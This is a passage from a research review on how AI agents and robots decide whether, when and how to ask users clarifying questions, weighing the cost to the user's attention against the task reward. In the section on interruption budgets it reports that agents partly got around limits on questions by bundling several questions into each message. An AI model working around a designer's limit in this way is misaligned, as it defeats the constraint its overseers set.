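To find out whether they do, Zhang and colleagues showed two professional annotators 120 pairs of conversations, each pair from the same model working on the same task. The annotators, who didn't know the calculated costs, said which conversation was more tiring overall and then which had the more burdensome questions. In 60 of the pairs, the two conversations had equal numbers of optional questions and similar lengths, but their attention costs differed by at least half a unit.

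The table shows how often various measures matched the annotators' choice of conversation in those 60 pairs, excluding answers of "same". Choosing at random would match 50 percent of the time.

| Measure | Agreement on which was more tiring |
|---|---|
| Full attention cost | 75.0% |
| Question value alone | 73.6% |
| Readability alone | 57.3% |
| Number of words in the questions | 56.7% |

Conversations were tiring when they contained questions that weren't worth asking. Long questions made little difference, but this was a weak test of length and readability. The researchers had excluded pairs with very different lengths, and the readability surcharge typically differed by only 0.1 units within a pair, compared with 0.7 for the value surcharge.

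In the other 60 pairs, one agent could ask at most one optional question and the other had no limit. In 90.8 percent of their answers, the annotators said that the conversation with more questions had the more burdensome questions. But they found that conversation more tiring overall in only 62.5 percent of their answers, so the number of questions is a poor guide to how tiring a whole conversation is.

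There were only two annotators, and the margin of error on the 75 percent figure runs from about 65 to 85 percent. The annotators were also reading conversations they had not taken part in, with language models playing the users. A traveller trying to change a flight before the gate closes may react differently to a needless question than an annotator reading the exchange.

### Interruption budgets

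An interruption budget is a fixed limit on the number of optional questions an agent may ask during a task. Zhang and colleagues tested limits of one, two and three with eight language models on 382 tasks. The tasks covered online shopping and customer service for retailers, airlines and phone companies. A user simulator started each conversation with a general goal and gave details only when asked. The agent received its limit at the start. Once the agent reached the limit, the program blocked further optional questions and told it to continue with the information it had.

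| Limit | Optional messages per task | Attention cost | Cut in cost | Reward out of 100 | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 0.84 | 1.2 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 1.45 | 2.1 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 1.90 | 2.8 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 2.84 | 4.4 | – | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

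An agent that never asks already earns 72 percent of the reward, so the share of total reward understates the effect of the limits. The last column is a better guide. With a limit of one question, the agent loses half of what it could have gained by asking.

Agents partly got around the limits by packing more into each message. With a limit of one, 64 percent of optional messages contained several questions, compared with 53 percent with no limit. Even so, the number of separate questions fell by 68 percent, from 5.4 to 1.7 per task. Including the required messages shrinks the savings much more. Users had to answer between three and four of those per task whatever the limit, and counting each as one unit reduces the savings to 38, 27 and 17 percent.

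The effect of a limit also depends on the task. In the shopping tasks, a limit of one question kept 93 percent of the gain from asking, because a shopper can state a size, a colour and a maximum price in a single reply. The same limit kept only 20 to 35 percent in the three customer-service settings. A limit of three increased the demand on shoppers' attention by 10 percent, apparently because some models treated the limit as a suggestion to ask more.

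### How much reward a user would give up

Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on the user's exchange rate between reward and attention. Zhang and colleagues calculate a break-even valuation, the rate at which a user should be indifferent between two agents:

Break-even valuation = reward lost / attention cost saved

Limiting the agent to three questions, rather than letting it ask freely, lowers reward by 2.8 points and saves about 1.6 units, so the user breaks even if avoiding one unit is worth about 1.8 points. The break-even value is 2.2 points for a limit of one question and 1.8 for a limit of two. A limit is therefore better only for users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit.

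The same arithmetic helps in choosing the limit on questions. On average, the first allowed question adds 5.8 points of reward per unit of the user's attention. Raising the limit from one to two adds 3.3 points per extra unit, and raising it further adds less than 2. A user who values a unit of attention at 3 points should choose a limit of two, and one who values it at 5 should choose a limit of one. If the user values it at more than 5.8 points, the agent shouldn't ask at all.

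Over 100 tasks, a limit of one would spare the user about 200 messages but lose 7.1 points of reward per task, roughly equivalent to seven more failed tasks. Few users could say how many points of reward a unit of their attention is worth, but they could say whether they would answer 28 extra messages to prevent one failure. A shopper probably wouldn't do so to avoid getting the wrong brand of milk, but a traveller would gladly do so to avoid getting a ticket for the wrong day. The benchmark's reward treats these failures alike, so a designer can't simply apply its break-even valuation to a task with higher stakes.

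### Asking sparingly, and a gate that chose badly

A hard limit is crude because it blocks the fourth question however important it is. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried two gentler methods. In the first, they told the agent that questions take up the user's time and that it should ask only when it couldn't proceed otherwise. This reduced attention cost by just 16 percent and reward by 2.4 points. The agent lost about 3.4 points of reward for each unit of attention cost it saved, compared with about 2 under a hard limit.

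The second method was a gate modelled on the value-of-information agent of Dong and colleagues. Like that agent, the model drafted a few questions and estimated how the replies would change the probability of each interpretation. The best question passed the gate if the estimated rise in the probability of the most likely interpretation was more than about 0.27. Compared with an agent that asked freely, the gated agent had a 4 percent higher attention cost and earned 2 points less reward.

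The gate was lenient. In a sample of reviews by three GPT models, the best question passed the threshold 82 percent of the time, and in the customer-service tasks, a question that still failed after two rewrites went to the user anyway. Raising the threshold to 0.5 and enforcing every rejection halved the number of questions, but the agent earned 4.2 points less than one with a simple limit and the same average demand on the user's attention. Agents that already had a limit of one to three questions asked as often as before when the original threshold was added, but the judge rated their questions 8.8 points lower out of 100, and they earned 4.6 points less reward for the same demand on the user's attention.

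One likely reason is that the gate, like information gain, measured certainty and did not account for losses. When "shred" has a 0.9 chance, the useful question about the desk papers can raise the top probability by only 0.1, so the gate would block it. The gate would still allow the pointless question about why the owner wants the desk cleared.

The model's estimates may also have been poor. Among the questions that passed, the expected gain in certainty did not correlate with the judge's rating of their value. The model had to invent the possible interpretations, whereas the guessing games supplied complete lists. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using this version of the method in customer service, but it doesn't show how well an agent would do if it estimated losses as well as probabilities.

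### Checking each question against memory

Zhang and colleagues had more success with what they call memory-guided review. When the agent proposes an optional question, a second call to the same model decides whether to approve it, replace it with a better one or block it. The model blocks a question if the user has already answered it or the agent can look up the answer. It checks this against a memory of everything the user has said, word for word, along with a summary of the task and links to the evidence. The user's words are stored separately from what the agent has found with its tools, so that the agent doesn't mistake a fact about the shop's stock for something the customer wants.

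With the same limit on questions, the review reduced attention cost by a further 13 percent and lowered reward by 0.8 points. The agent asked 20 percent fewer of the questions the judge had rated 4 or lower, but only 5 percent fewer of those rated 8 or higher. It earned about the same reward as an agent with the same average attention cost and no review. The review added an average of 1.8 model calls and 8 seconds per task.

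Review without memory did more harm than good. The model saw only recent parts of the conversation, and it blocked useful and useless questions at about the same rate. Memory helps the model avoid repeating questions. In the phone-company tasks, 36 percent of GPT-6-Astra's questions about which phone line the customer meant were repeats. Letting the model see more of the recent conversation reduced this to 18 percent, and the permanent record reduced it to 1 percent.

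The improvement in question quality is less certain than the saving. On a sample of 1,989 questions, review raised the main judge's average rating by 3.5 points out of 100. The average rating from a second judge, Grok-4.6, rose by 0.7, which could be chance. Grok-4.6 agreed with human annotators 77 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the main judge.

A rating of the questions an agent asks also misses the ones it should have asked. Each simulated shopper withheld an average of seven requirements, and even agents with no limit discovered only 31 percent of them. Agents with a limit discovered 28 percent, and review lowered this to 23 percent. The reviewing model often treated a list of available sizes on a product page as a reason not to ask which size the shopper wanted.

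The researchers then changed the rule for shopping so that the model could block a question only by citing the user's earlier answer, naming a tool that would return the answer, or explaining why no answer could change what the agent did. A question that meets the last condition also has zero value in the value-of-information calculation. With three GPT models, the new rule raised the reward from 40.0 to 45.2. It seemed to lower the reward on a small set of retail tasks, so the researchers used it only for shopping.

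### Some models ask much better than others

The eight models differed widely in how much they gained from their questions. The last column shows which limit, if any, would suit a user who would give up 3 points of reward to avoid one unit of attention cost.

| Model | Reward without asking | Gain from unlimited questions | Gain per unit of attention cost | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 51.5 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 3 |
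| Grok-4.6 | 36.3 | 29.7 | 7.3 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.4 | 14.6 | 3.3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 42.4 | 14.5 | 1.9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 17.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

Models that asked more didn't necessarily gain more. In the phone-company tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 optional questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. General ability doesn't explain the differences either, since Grok-4.3 had the second-highest reward without asking and came sixth in gain per unit. It makes sense to give a better questioner a higher limit, because each of its questions helps the user more.

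However, GPT-6-Astra also sent its phone customers nearly 12 required messages per task, such as instructions for fixing the phone. The formula does not penalize these messages.

### Yes/no, open and visual questions

The form of a question affects how long it takes to answer and how much the agent learns. Kwon and colleagues built a robot that receives a request such as "Find the cabinet" in a home with several cabinets. It explores until it has found about five candidates, then asks about a feature that only some of them have, such as "Is there a TV on top?", and discards every cabinet that doesn't fit the answer. They compared it with a robot that asks open questions about each candidate, such as "What is the color and material of the target cabinet?"

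In simulated homes, the yes/no method averaged 2.2 questions and reached the right object 23.7 percent of the time. The open method averaged 4.1 questions and succeeded 17.5 percent of the time. The success rates are low mainly because the robot often failed to find the right object.

Kwon and colleagues then gave both sets of questions to 20 people online. Each participant looked at pictures of five objects in turn and answered 13 yes/no questions by pressing a button and 27 open questions by typing. All 20 preferred the yes/no questions overall, and they chose them in 96 of 100 direct comparisons. Multiplying the median time per question by the number of questions gives about 35 seconds for the yes/no questions and more than four minutes for the open ones.

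The conditions differed in several ways. The open condition had twice as many questions, and typing is slower than pressing a button, so spoken answers might narrow the gap. But the typical open answer was a single Korean word of three characters, which takes far less than nine seconds to type, so most of the time presumably went on reading the question, studying the picture and deciding what to write. The participants were colleagues and acquaintances, all in their twenties or thirties, who had responded to the researchers' announcements.

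These short answers also show why it is risky to measure burden with simulated users. The language model that played the user in the simulated homes wrote an average of 460 tokens per task in reply to about four open questions, including descriptions of the wood grain. Counting those tokens would greatly overestimate how much real people write.

A yes/no answer carries little information, so a mistake in it does more damage than a mistake in an open answer. When the researchers reversed 20 percent of the answers, the success rate of the yes/no method fell from 23.7 to 17.1 percent, because a wrong answer usually permanently rules out the right object. With open questions, they changed only the detail in question, such as the colour. The rest of the description still helped the robot, and the success rate fell only from 17.5 to 16.9 percent. A "don't know" button is a useful precaution, since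 the yes/no method still succeeded 21.2 percent of the time when 20 percent of the replies were "I don't know".

Multiple-choice questions fall between the two forms. For the four cups in the earlier example, the robot needed two yes/no questions at a cost of 3 each. A single question that listed all four cups would be better if it cost less than 6. None of these experiments timed multiple-choice questions, but their cost probably rises when the options are harder to take in, as a list of forty cabinets would be compared with four cups.

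A robot can also show the options. In *A Comparison of Visualisation Methods for Disambiguating Verbal Requests in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sibirtseva, Karaoguz and colleagues, 2018), 29 people asked a robot arm for Lego blocks by colour and shape. If several blocks fitted the description, the system highlighted them all and waited for the person to say more. When the remaining blocks looked identical, it numbered them, making the display a multiple-choice question. A hidden human operator interpreted the speech.

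Participants saw the highlights through a projector that lit up the table, on a monitor beside it, or in a mixed-reality headset. They took about the same time to make a request with each display, but 25 of the 29 preferred the projector. On a seven-point scale of how much the display got in the way, they rated the projector 1.9, the monitor 3.5 and the headset 4.0. So two ways of asking can take about the same time but bother people to different degrees. Sibirtseva and colleagues didn't include a robot that asked aloud or pointed, so their experiment can't show whether highlighting is better than a spoken question. A robot that points and asks "this one?", like the one in FETCH-POMDP, combines a yes/no question with a visual aid.

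The burden of a question also depends on the one before it. A robot that always asks about whatever it is least certain of may jump from the weight of a knife to the colour of a cup. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that such questions can slow down the person teaching the robot or cause more wrong answers, which cancels some of the benefit of choosing informative questions. They tested three strategies with 26 people and a small humanoid robot. In the first, the robot asked about whatever it was least certain of; in the second, it kept the questions in an order that was easy to follow; and the third combined the two aims. They found the combined strategy a good compromise between what the robot learned and how hard the person had to work. A formula that scores each message separately and adds up the scores misses this effect.

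### Different people and different moments

Even a careful average can be wrong for a particular user. In the game from *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, two groups of players acted on the same written requests, but only one group could see labels on the robot's parts, the names of rooms or a guide to the controls. Players without this information reported a higher workload on the NASA-TLX. In both groups, clearer requests went with lower workload. A request like "Connect the Vornak to the Torvin" is much easier for someone who can see which part is which. Novices would probably also find it harder than experts to choose between two technical options offered by an agent.

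Practice also reduces the burden. The people who asked for Lego blocks took an average of 20.6 seconds per request in their first session and 14.4 seconds in their third, whichever display they used. They got faster partly because they had learned which words the system understood. Measurements taken on newcomers will therefore overestimate the burden on regular users.

Simulated users add another source of error, because their designers decide how much information the users volunteer. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of their test with the benchmarks' original instructions for the simulated user. With no limit on questions, the attention cost fell by 47 percent for GPT-6-Astra and 24 percent for GPT-4.1. Limiting questions still reduced this cost, but memory-guided review helped less reliably. With a limit of one question, the review had raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points in the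 earlier test, but it lowered the reward by 2.5 points under the original instructions. Nobody knows which instructions make simulated users behave more like real customers.

The burden of a question on the same person can also change within an hour, although the attention-cost formula assigns it the same 1.4 units whether the user is idle or rushing to finish something. Suppose that asking about the papers causes the owner a loss of 0.2 while they are making tea and 4 while they are in a meeting. If the chance of "shred" is 0.9, the robot should ask in either case, because archiving without asking has an expected loss of 4.5. If the chance is 0.3, archiving has an expected loss of 1.5, so the robot should ask while the owner is making tea but archive the papers during the meeting, unless the question can wait until the meeting ends.

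## When in a task to ask

If a robot waits until its owner is out of a meeting to ask a question, it must either stand idle or continue with work that may be wrong. Continuing can also help, because the robot may find the answer itself or learn enough to ask a better question.

Suppose a software agent needs ten steps to prepare a sales report for "last quarter". The user may mean the calendar quarter or the company's fiscal quarter, and the agent's best guess has a 0.6 chance of being right. The loss is 1 for each step the agent has to redo, normally 1 for a question, and 15 for delivering a report on the wrong quarter. If the agent never asks, its expected loss is 0.4 × 15 = 6. The table gives the expected loss from asking before the first step and after the fifth.

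| Situation | Ask at the start | Ask after step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step depends on the quarter | 1 | 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 |
| The same, but the user is in a meeting at the start, when a question costs 4 | 4 | 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 |
| The first five steps are the same for both quarters and have an even chance of revealing the answer | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

In the last situation, the first five steps might include logging in, finding the sales database and opening last year's report, which may show what kind of quarter the company uses. The agent needs to do all this anyway, so it loses nothing by waiting to ask. The number of steps it has taken matters less than how many of them depended on the answer.

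### Four kinds of missing information

To measure how timing affects real work, researchers need long tasks with known gaps in the instructions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds 285 such tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro has agents repair real programs. The researchers started with tasks on which agents did reasonably well when they had full instructions. A language model then split each instruction into pieces and sorted the pieces into four kinds.

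| Kind | What the agent lacks without it | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce | "Write the summary", but of what, and for whom? |
| Constraint | A rule or limit | "Book a reasonable flight", but on what budget? |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", but where is it? |
| Context | Background knowledge | "Send the report to the team", but which team? |

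The model also scored each piece on how much the agent would need it and how easily the agent could guess it. These scores helped the researchers choose one or two pieces to delete.

An instruction can look incomplete without causing any trouble, so Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each shortened instruction. They called a gap outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the results varied, and benign if the agents always filled it correctly. They also removed shortened instructions that had become a different task. For example, "Find all users between 18 and 34" becomes a clear but different request without the ages.

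On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 original tasks in at least one of three attempts, partly because the researchers had chosen tasks that models could solve. It solved 47 of the shortened versions when it could not ask questions, and 78 when it could ask a simulated user. Answers therefore helped, but these results don't show at what point in a task the agent needs them.

### How the value of an answer declines

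Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied the timing of clarification separately from the agent's ability to notice missing information. They took 84 of the LHAW tasks and supplied the missing information at fixed points, without waiting for the agent to ask. They first counted how many actions each model took with full instructions. After 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of that number, they inserted a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." In other runs, the agent had the information from the start or never received it. They completed more than 6,000 runs with four models, but used all four only on MCP-Atlas.

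The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, in percent.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
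| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

The steepest decline is for goals on MCP-Atlas. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10 percent message arrived after the first or second action and the 30 percent message after the sixth at the latest. In one task, the user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", meaning CSV, but the models chose JSON. An early message fixed this. When the message came halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions, and when it came at 90 percent, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

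Gulati and colleagues conclude that an agent should settle the goal within the first 10 percent of a task but can ask about inputs until about halfway. Their figures support the advice about goals on MCP-Atlas, but the difference in timing between goals and inputs is doubtful. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about inputs given 30 percent of the way through the task raised success by only 3 points, about one case in 28. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about goals still helped at 90 percent.

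On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all did better than no answer, although the paper's summary also states that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The clearest case of a late answer doing worse is on MCP-Atlas, for input given 90 percent of the way through, but the drop below "never told" was only about two cases. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task, which may also explain why some early messages did better than full instructions.

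The rest of the experiment provides little evidence about when to ask. Constraints made no difference on MCP-Atlas even when the agent had them from the start, and there were too few context tasks to judge. On TheAgentCompany, even fully informed agents succeeded at most 29 percent of the time.

Before the experiment, the researchers had proposed an upper limit on the value of an answer at time t:

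Value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

Here C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. The formula assumes that the agent can't redo those actions, but in most office work and programming it can. If every step of the sales report depends on the quarter, C is 1 after the first step, so by the formula an answer is worthless from then on. Yet asking after step five still reduces the expected loss from 6 to 3.

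Gulati and colleagues also counted how many of the agent's actions before each message were ones that a fully informed agent did not take. On TheAgentCompany, their share rose from zero at the 10 percent point to 22 percent at the 90 percent point, because most tasks begin with actions the agent needs in any case, such as opening a browser. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38 to 53 percent. These figures are upper limits on the share of wasted actions, since an agent that searches the wrong tables may learn something useful.

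### Questions that only arise later

Even if early answers are worth more, an agent often can't ask everything before it starts, because it doesn't yet know what to ask. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks with three to five gaps each. The agent can discover many of these gaps only by looking at the files. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" seems clear until the agent finds that nothing in the database defines "quick".

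On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had only the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements were often in the description. Trinh and colleagues designed the gaps to emerge during the work, so asking early probably misses less in ordinary requests. Still, an agent that can ask only at the start will miss some of what it needs to know.

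The cabinet-finding robot built by Kwon and colleagues also benefits from looking around before it asks. When it asked after finding four candidates instead of the usual five, its success rate fell from 23.7 to 19.4 percent. Waiting for a sixth raised the rate by 1.8 points but made the search longer.

A sensible compromise is for the agent to ask what the result should be before starting, and to ask about details when it reaches the first step that depends on them. Models don't do this reliably on their own. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which three models from 2025 could ask questions at any point and were told that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

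For missing goals, this is much later than the MCP-Atlas results support. But timing made no clear difference on TheAgentCompany itself, so the sessions can't show how much the models lost by asking late. Claude succeeded in 11 percent of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 percent, even though Claude asked later and less often.

### Finding a break in the user's work

The best moment for an agent to ask a question may be a bad time to interrupt the user. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether a computer could choose a better moment by following the structure of the user's task. They first showed 25 people recordings of someone editing a document, writing a summary of a video and searching the web, and had them mark where each step ended. They expected interruptions to be least disruptive at the boundaries that most people agreed on. Bailey and Konstan (2006) reason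 that a person at a boundary has finished one task and has not yet turned their full attention to the next.

Sixteen other people then did these tasks. In most rounds, a news story filled the screen and they had to choose a headline for it. The story appeared at a moment predicted to be good, such as just after a correction, at one predicted to be bad, such as in the middle of typing, or at random. Annoyance was 56 percent higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, and frustration was 49 percent higher. The timing had no significant effect on how long the main task took.

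The experiment is good evidence that timing affects how people feel about an interruption, but the percentages may not carry over to questions from an agent. A clarifying question might annoy users less than a news quiz, because it concerns work they want done. Some of the badly timed interruptions were also especially disruptive, because the news story blocked the video that people were trying to watch.

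Studies of programmers have found similar results. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, observed 15 professionals for five working days with an assistant that offered to improve their code. The programmers took up 52 percent of the offers made just after a commit, when they had saved a finished set of changes. After they had rejected an edit by the AI, they took up only 31 percent of offers and actively dismissed 62 percent. When the assistant stepped in because a request was unclear, the closest case to a clarifying question, they took up 46 percent.

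The assistant offered different kinds of help at these moments, so timing doesn't explain the whole difference. A review of finished code may be more welcome than another attempt at an edit the programmer has just rejected. An earlier experiment, *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), also found that task boundaries were the most effective time to step in. The exception was messages sent after every completed block of code, which came too often, and people ignored about half of them.

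An agent can also ask less when it knows that the user is busy. In tests by Pu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when told that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The number of questions fell by more than half, while the benefit from asking fell by about a third, from 25.6 to 16.7 points of task progress.

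### A robot that interrupts someone on the move

A robot's distance from the person changes as both of them move, so a delay may also mean asking from further away. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested timing and distance together. Thirty students walked across a room to one of four workstations while trying to remember ten words. Each workstation was marked with three shapes and needed a pen of a particular colour, which a robot fetched. The robot asked one of three kinds of question:

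- whether the student was going to a particular workstation, naming all three shapes;
- whether the workstation had a particular shape;
- which workstation the student was going to.

The robot asked from 1.2, 3, 4.2 or 5 metres away, either at the start of the walk or in the middle. Each student did 15 rounds with a question and one without. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which brought the right pen whatever the student answered.

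The questions hardly affected memory. Students remembered about 75 percent of the words with or without them. The only significant difference was when the robot asked from 5 metres, where 95.7 percent of the words students wrote down were correct, compared with 97.9 percent without a question. But students rated the robot less helpful whenever it asked, whatever the distance, timing or wording, though often by less than a point on a five-point scale. They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from 5 metres or asked the open question.

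Timing made no significant difference, but this was a weak test. The students walked at about one metre every five seconds, so the start and the middle were probably less than a minute apart, and the students had to remember the words throughout. When the robot asked at the start, it always asked from 1.2 metres. The round without a question always came first, when the students may have been more alert. Because the robot always brought the right pen, nobody saw a question prevent a mistake, which may have made the questions seem pointless.

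Mannem and colleagues suggest that a robot should ask while it is close by, even if it might not need the answer, to avoid asking from across the room later. This is worthwhile only if the robot is likely enough to need the answer. For example, if a distant question is twice as burdensome as a nearby one, the chance of needing the answer must be above one half, ignoring any time the robot would lose by waiting.

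### Holding questions and grouping them

Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003), in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, describe a system that decides when to pass messages on to a user. It estimates what the user is doing from their calendar, computer activity, the sound in the room and the position of their head. For each message, it then calculates:

Net value of interrupting now = value if the user hears now − value if the user hears later − cost of disruption

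Horvitz and colleagues describe a system that holds a message when the disruption would outweigh the message's value. The weight given to disruption depends on what the user is doing, and users can set it with sliders. In a variant called bounded deferral, the device waits for a good moment but must deliver the message before a deadline. Adamczyk and Bailey propose much the same for urgent messages. Horvitz and colleagues don't test whether their system left users better off.

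An agent can use the same calculation for its questions. Suppose every step of the sales report depends on the quarter, and asking about it adds 4 to the expected loss during the user's meeting and 1 afterwards. Each step the agent takes without the answer adds another 0.4, so waiting is better than interrupting at the start if the meeting will end within seven steps. If the meeting is still going after seven steps, the agent shouldn't interrupt just because it has waited so long. An interruption can't recover the work already done, and the three remaining steps add only 1.2. A deadline for asking is more useful when the agent is approaching something worse than rework, such as a step it can't undo.

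An agent that holds its questions can also ask several at once. Kwon and colleagues tested this in a second study. Twenty people answered yes/no questions online from an imagined robot and could do other things while they waited. In one session, they waited 157 to 173 seconds and then answered three questions about five seconds apart. In the other, they waited about a minute before each question, so the total wait was nearly the same.

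Fourteen of the 20 people preferred getting the questions in a batch to having them spread out. The median time to answer was 5.28 seconds in the batch and 6.27 seconds when the questions were spread out, although only 12 people were faster with the batch. This is modest evidence, since 20 people choosing at random would favour the batch by at least 14 to 6 about 6 percent of the time. The researchers also didn't measure how much the interruptions disturbed what else people were doing.

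The study did not account for the drawback of saving questions for a batch. A robot that waits to ask which room the cabinet is in may search both the kitchen and the bedroom, when an early answer would have let it skip the kitchen. A question that could redirect the search is therefore often worth a separate interruption, while questions about the colour or the handles can wait until the robot has found some cabinets to compare.

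## How people answer questions, and the effects on trust and task time

A robot gains nothing by asking about the desk papers if the owner doesn't answer. With the losses used earlier and a 0.9 chance that the owner meant "shred", asking is worthwhile only if the owner answers at least 22 percent of the time. Researchers use the term "compliance" for the share of questions or requests that people answer or act on. They have measured it mainly for robots that were learning from a teacher or needed physical help, and less often for clarifying questions.

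### Teaching a robot that asks questions

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach simple concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot with two arms and ears that light up. The teachers used 24 paper cutouts on a table, which differed in colour, shape and size. The teacher placed one cutout above another and told the robot whether the pair was an example of the concept, such as a "house", which was any pink triangle above any square. The teacher could also test the robot by asking it whether a pair was a house.

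Each person taught four concepts, one in each of these modes:

- The robot never asked questions.
- It asked after every example that the teacher labelled.
- It asked under set conditions: after an example that taught it nothing new, or once more than 80 percent of the possible pairs would teach it nothing new.
- It asked when the teacher invited it to, by saying "Simon, do you have any questions?"

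The robot asked questions by requesting a change to the pair on the table, such as replacing the bottom piece with a large pink circle. To answer, the teacher had to make the swap and label the new pair. The researchers told participants they could ignore these requests. An experimenter entered what the teacher said and checked the output of the robot's camera, so recognition errors had little effect on the results.

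After the teacher showed it a house, the robot had to work out whether the colour, shape and size of each of the two pieces mattered. Each of these six features could matter or not, which gave 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. The robot looked for a pair that half of the remaining rules would count as a house. Either answer from the teacher eliminated half of the rules, so six such answers were enough to leave only one.

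That makes seven examples. *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (Cakmak, 2012), a thesis that covers the same experiment, gives a formula by which an ideal teacher would need only five. The teacher could show two houses that differ in everything irrelevant, then three pairs that each lack one essential feature. A teacher with a good plan can therefore use fewer examples than the robot's questions require.

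Most people did worse without the questions. The table shows the averages for each mode. Accuracy is an F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pairs. The last three columns are ratings from 1 to 7, and a higher control rating means the robot had more control.

| When the robot asked | Accuracy | Taught exactly | Minutes | Robot's control | Intelligence | Enjoyment |
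|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 77.8% | 6 of 24 | 6.8 | 2.50 | 4.08 | 4.92 |
| Every turn | 100% | 24 of 24 | 5.5 | 4.46 | 5.54 | 5.46 |
| Under set conditions | 98.6% | 23 of 24 | 5.7 | 3.25 | 5.12 | 5.46 |
| When invited | 97.5% | 20 of 24 | 6.3 | 3.25 | 5.75 | 6.04 |

Questions in any of the three modes made the robot more accurate and led people to rate it as more intelligent. Participants said it came up with combinations they had forgotten to consider. How well the robot learned did not differ significantly among the three modes. People enjoyed the session significantly more when they could invite questions than when the robot never asked.

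The comparison with the silent robot has two weaknesses. Participants always used the silent mode first, so they had less practice then. They also all taught the same concept in each mode, such as "house" to the silent robot and "snowman" to the robot that asked every turn. The researchers designed the concepts to be equally hard, but participants found some more intuitive than others.

### Better learning without shorter sessions

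Sessions with questions took less time on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The robot that asked every turn learned its concept after an average of 8.3 labelled examples, but sessions in every mode lasted about 20 turns, including tests, because people kept going after the robot had finished learning. If the teacher can't tell when to stop, questions can reduce the number of examples a robot needs without saving the teacher time.

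Participants also estimated how often the robot would identify future pairs correctly. For the silent robot, they guessed 88 percent on average, about 10 points too high. For the robots that asked questions, they guessed between 91 and 95 percent, 4 to 6 points too low. So the questions gave people a somewhat more accurate idea of what the robot could do, and people underestimated it instead of overestimating it. Overestimating is more dangerous because the teacher stops teaching early and then relies on a robot that has learned the wrong rule.

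Clarification experiments have also had mixed results on task time. In the object-fetching test by Whitney and colleagues, selective questioning improved accuracy when the items were close together but did not save time. Each trial ended when the robot picked an item, so the measured time excluded the time a person would need to deal with a wrong choice.

In that test, asking got about 11 more requests in 100 right on average and added 59 seconds over all 100, so by a rough calculation it saves time overall if correcting a wrong pick takes more than about five seconds. Fetching the right spoon after the wrong one would usually take longer than that. An experiment that stops the clock at the first action therefore tends to make asking look slower than it is.

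### Who decides when the robot asks

Constant questions reduced people's sense of control. Teachers rated the robot's control at 4.46 when it asked a question every turn. This was significantly higher than in any other mode, though close to the middle of the scale, where teacher and robot have equal control. Some people liked being asked every turn because it made teaching easy. Others found it annoying or lost track of what they were trying to teach, and one said the questions "turned my brain off".

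At the end, participants had to choose between the robot that asked under set conditions and the one that waited for an invitation. Two-thirds preferred to invite the questions, and a third preferred the robot to decide, mostly because this took less effort. This is weak evidence of a general preference, since 24 people choosing at random would favour inviting by at least 16 to 8 about 8 percent of the time. The survey also identified the two sessions by their concepts, "alien" and "ice cream", so some people may have chosen the concept they found easier to teach.

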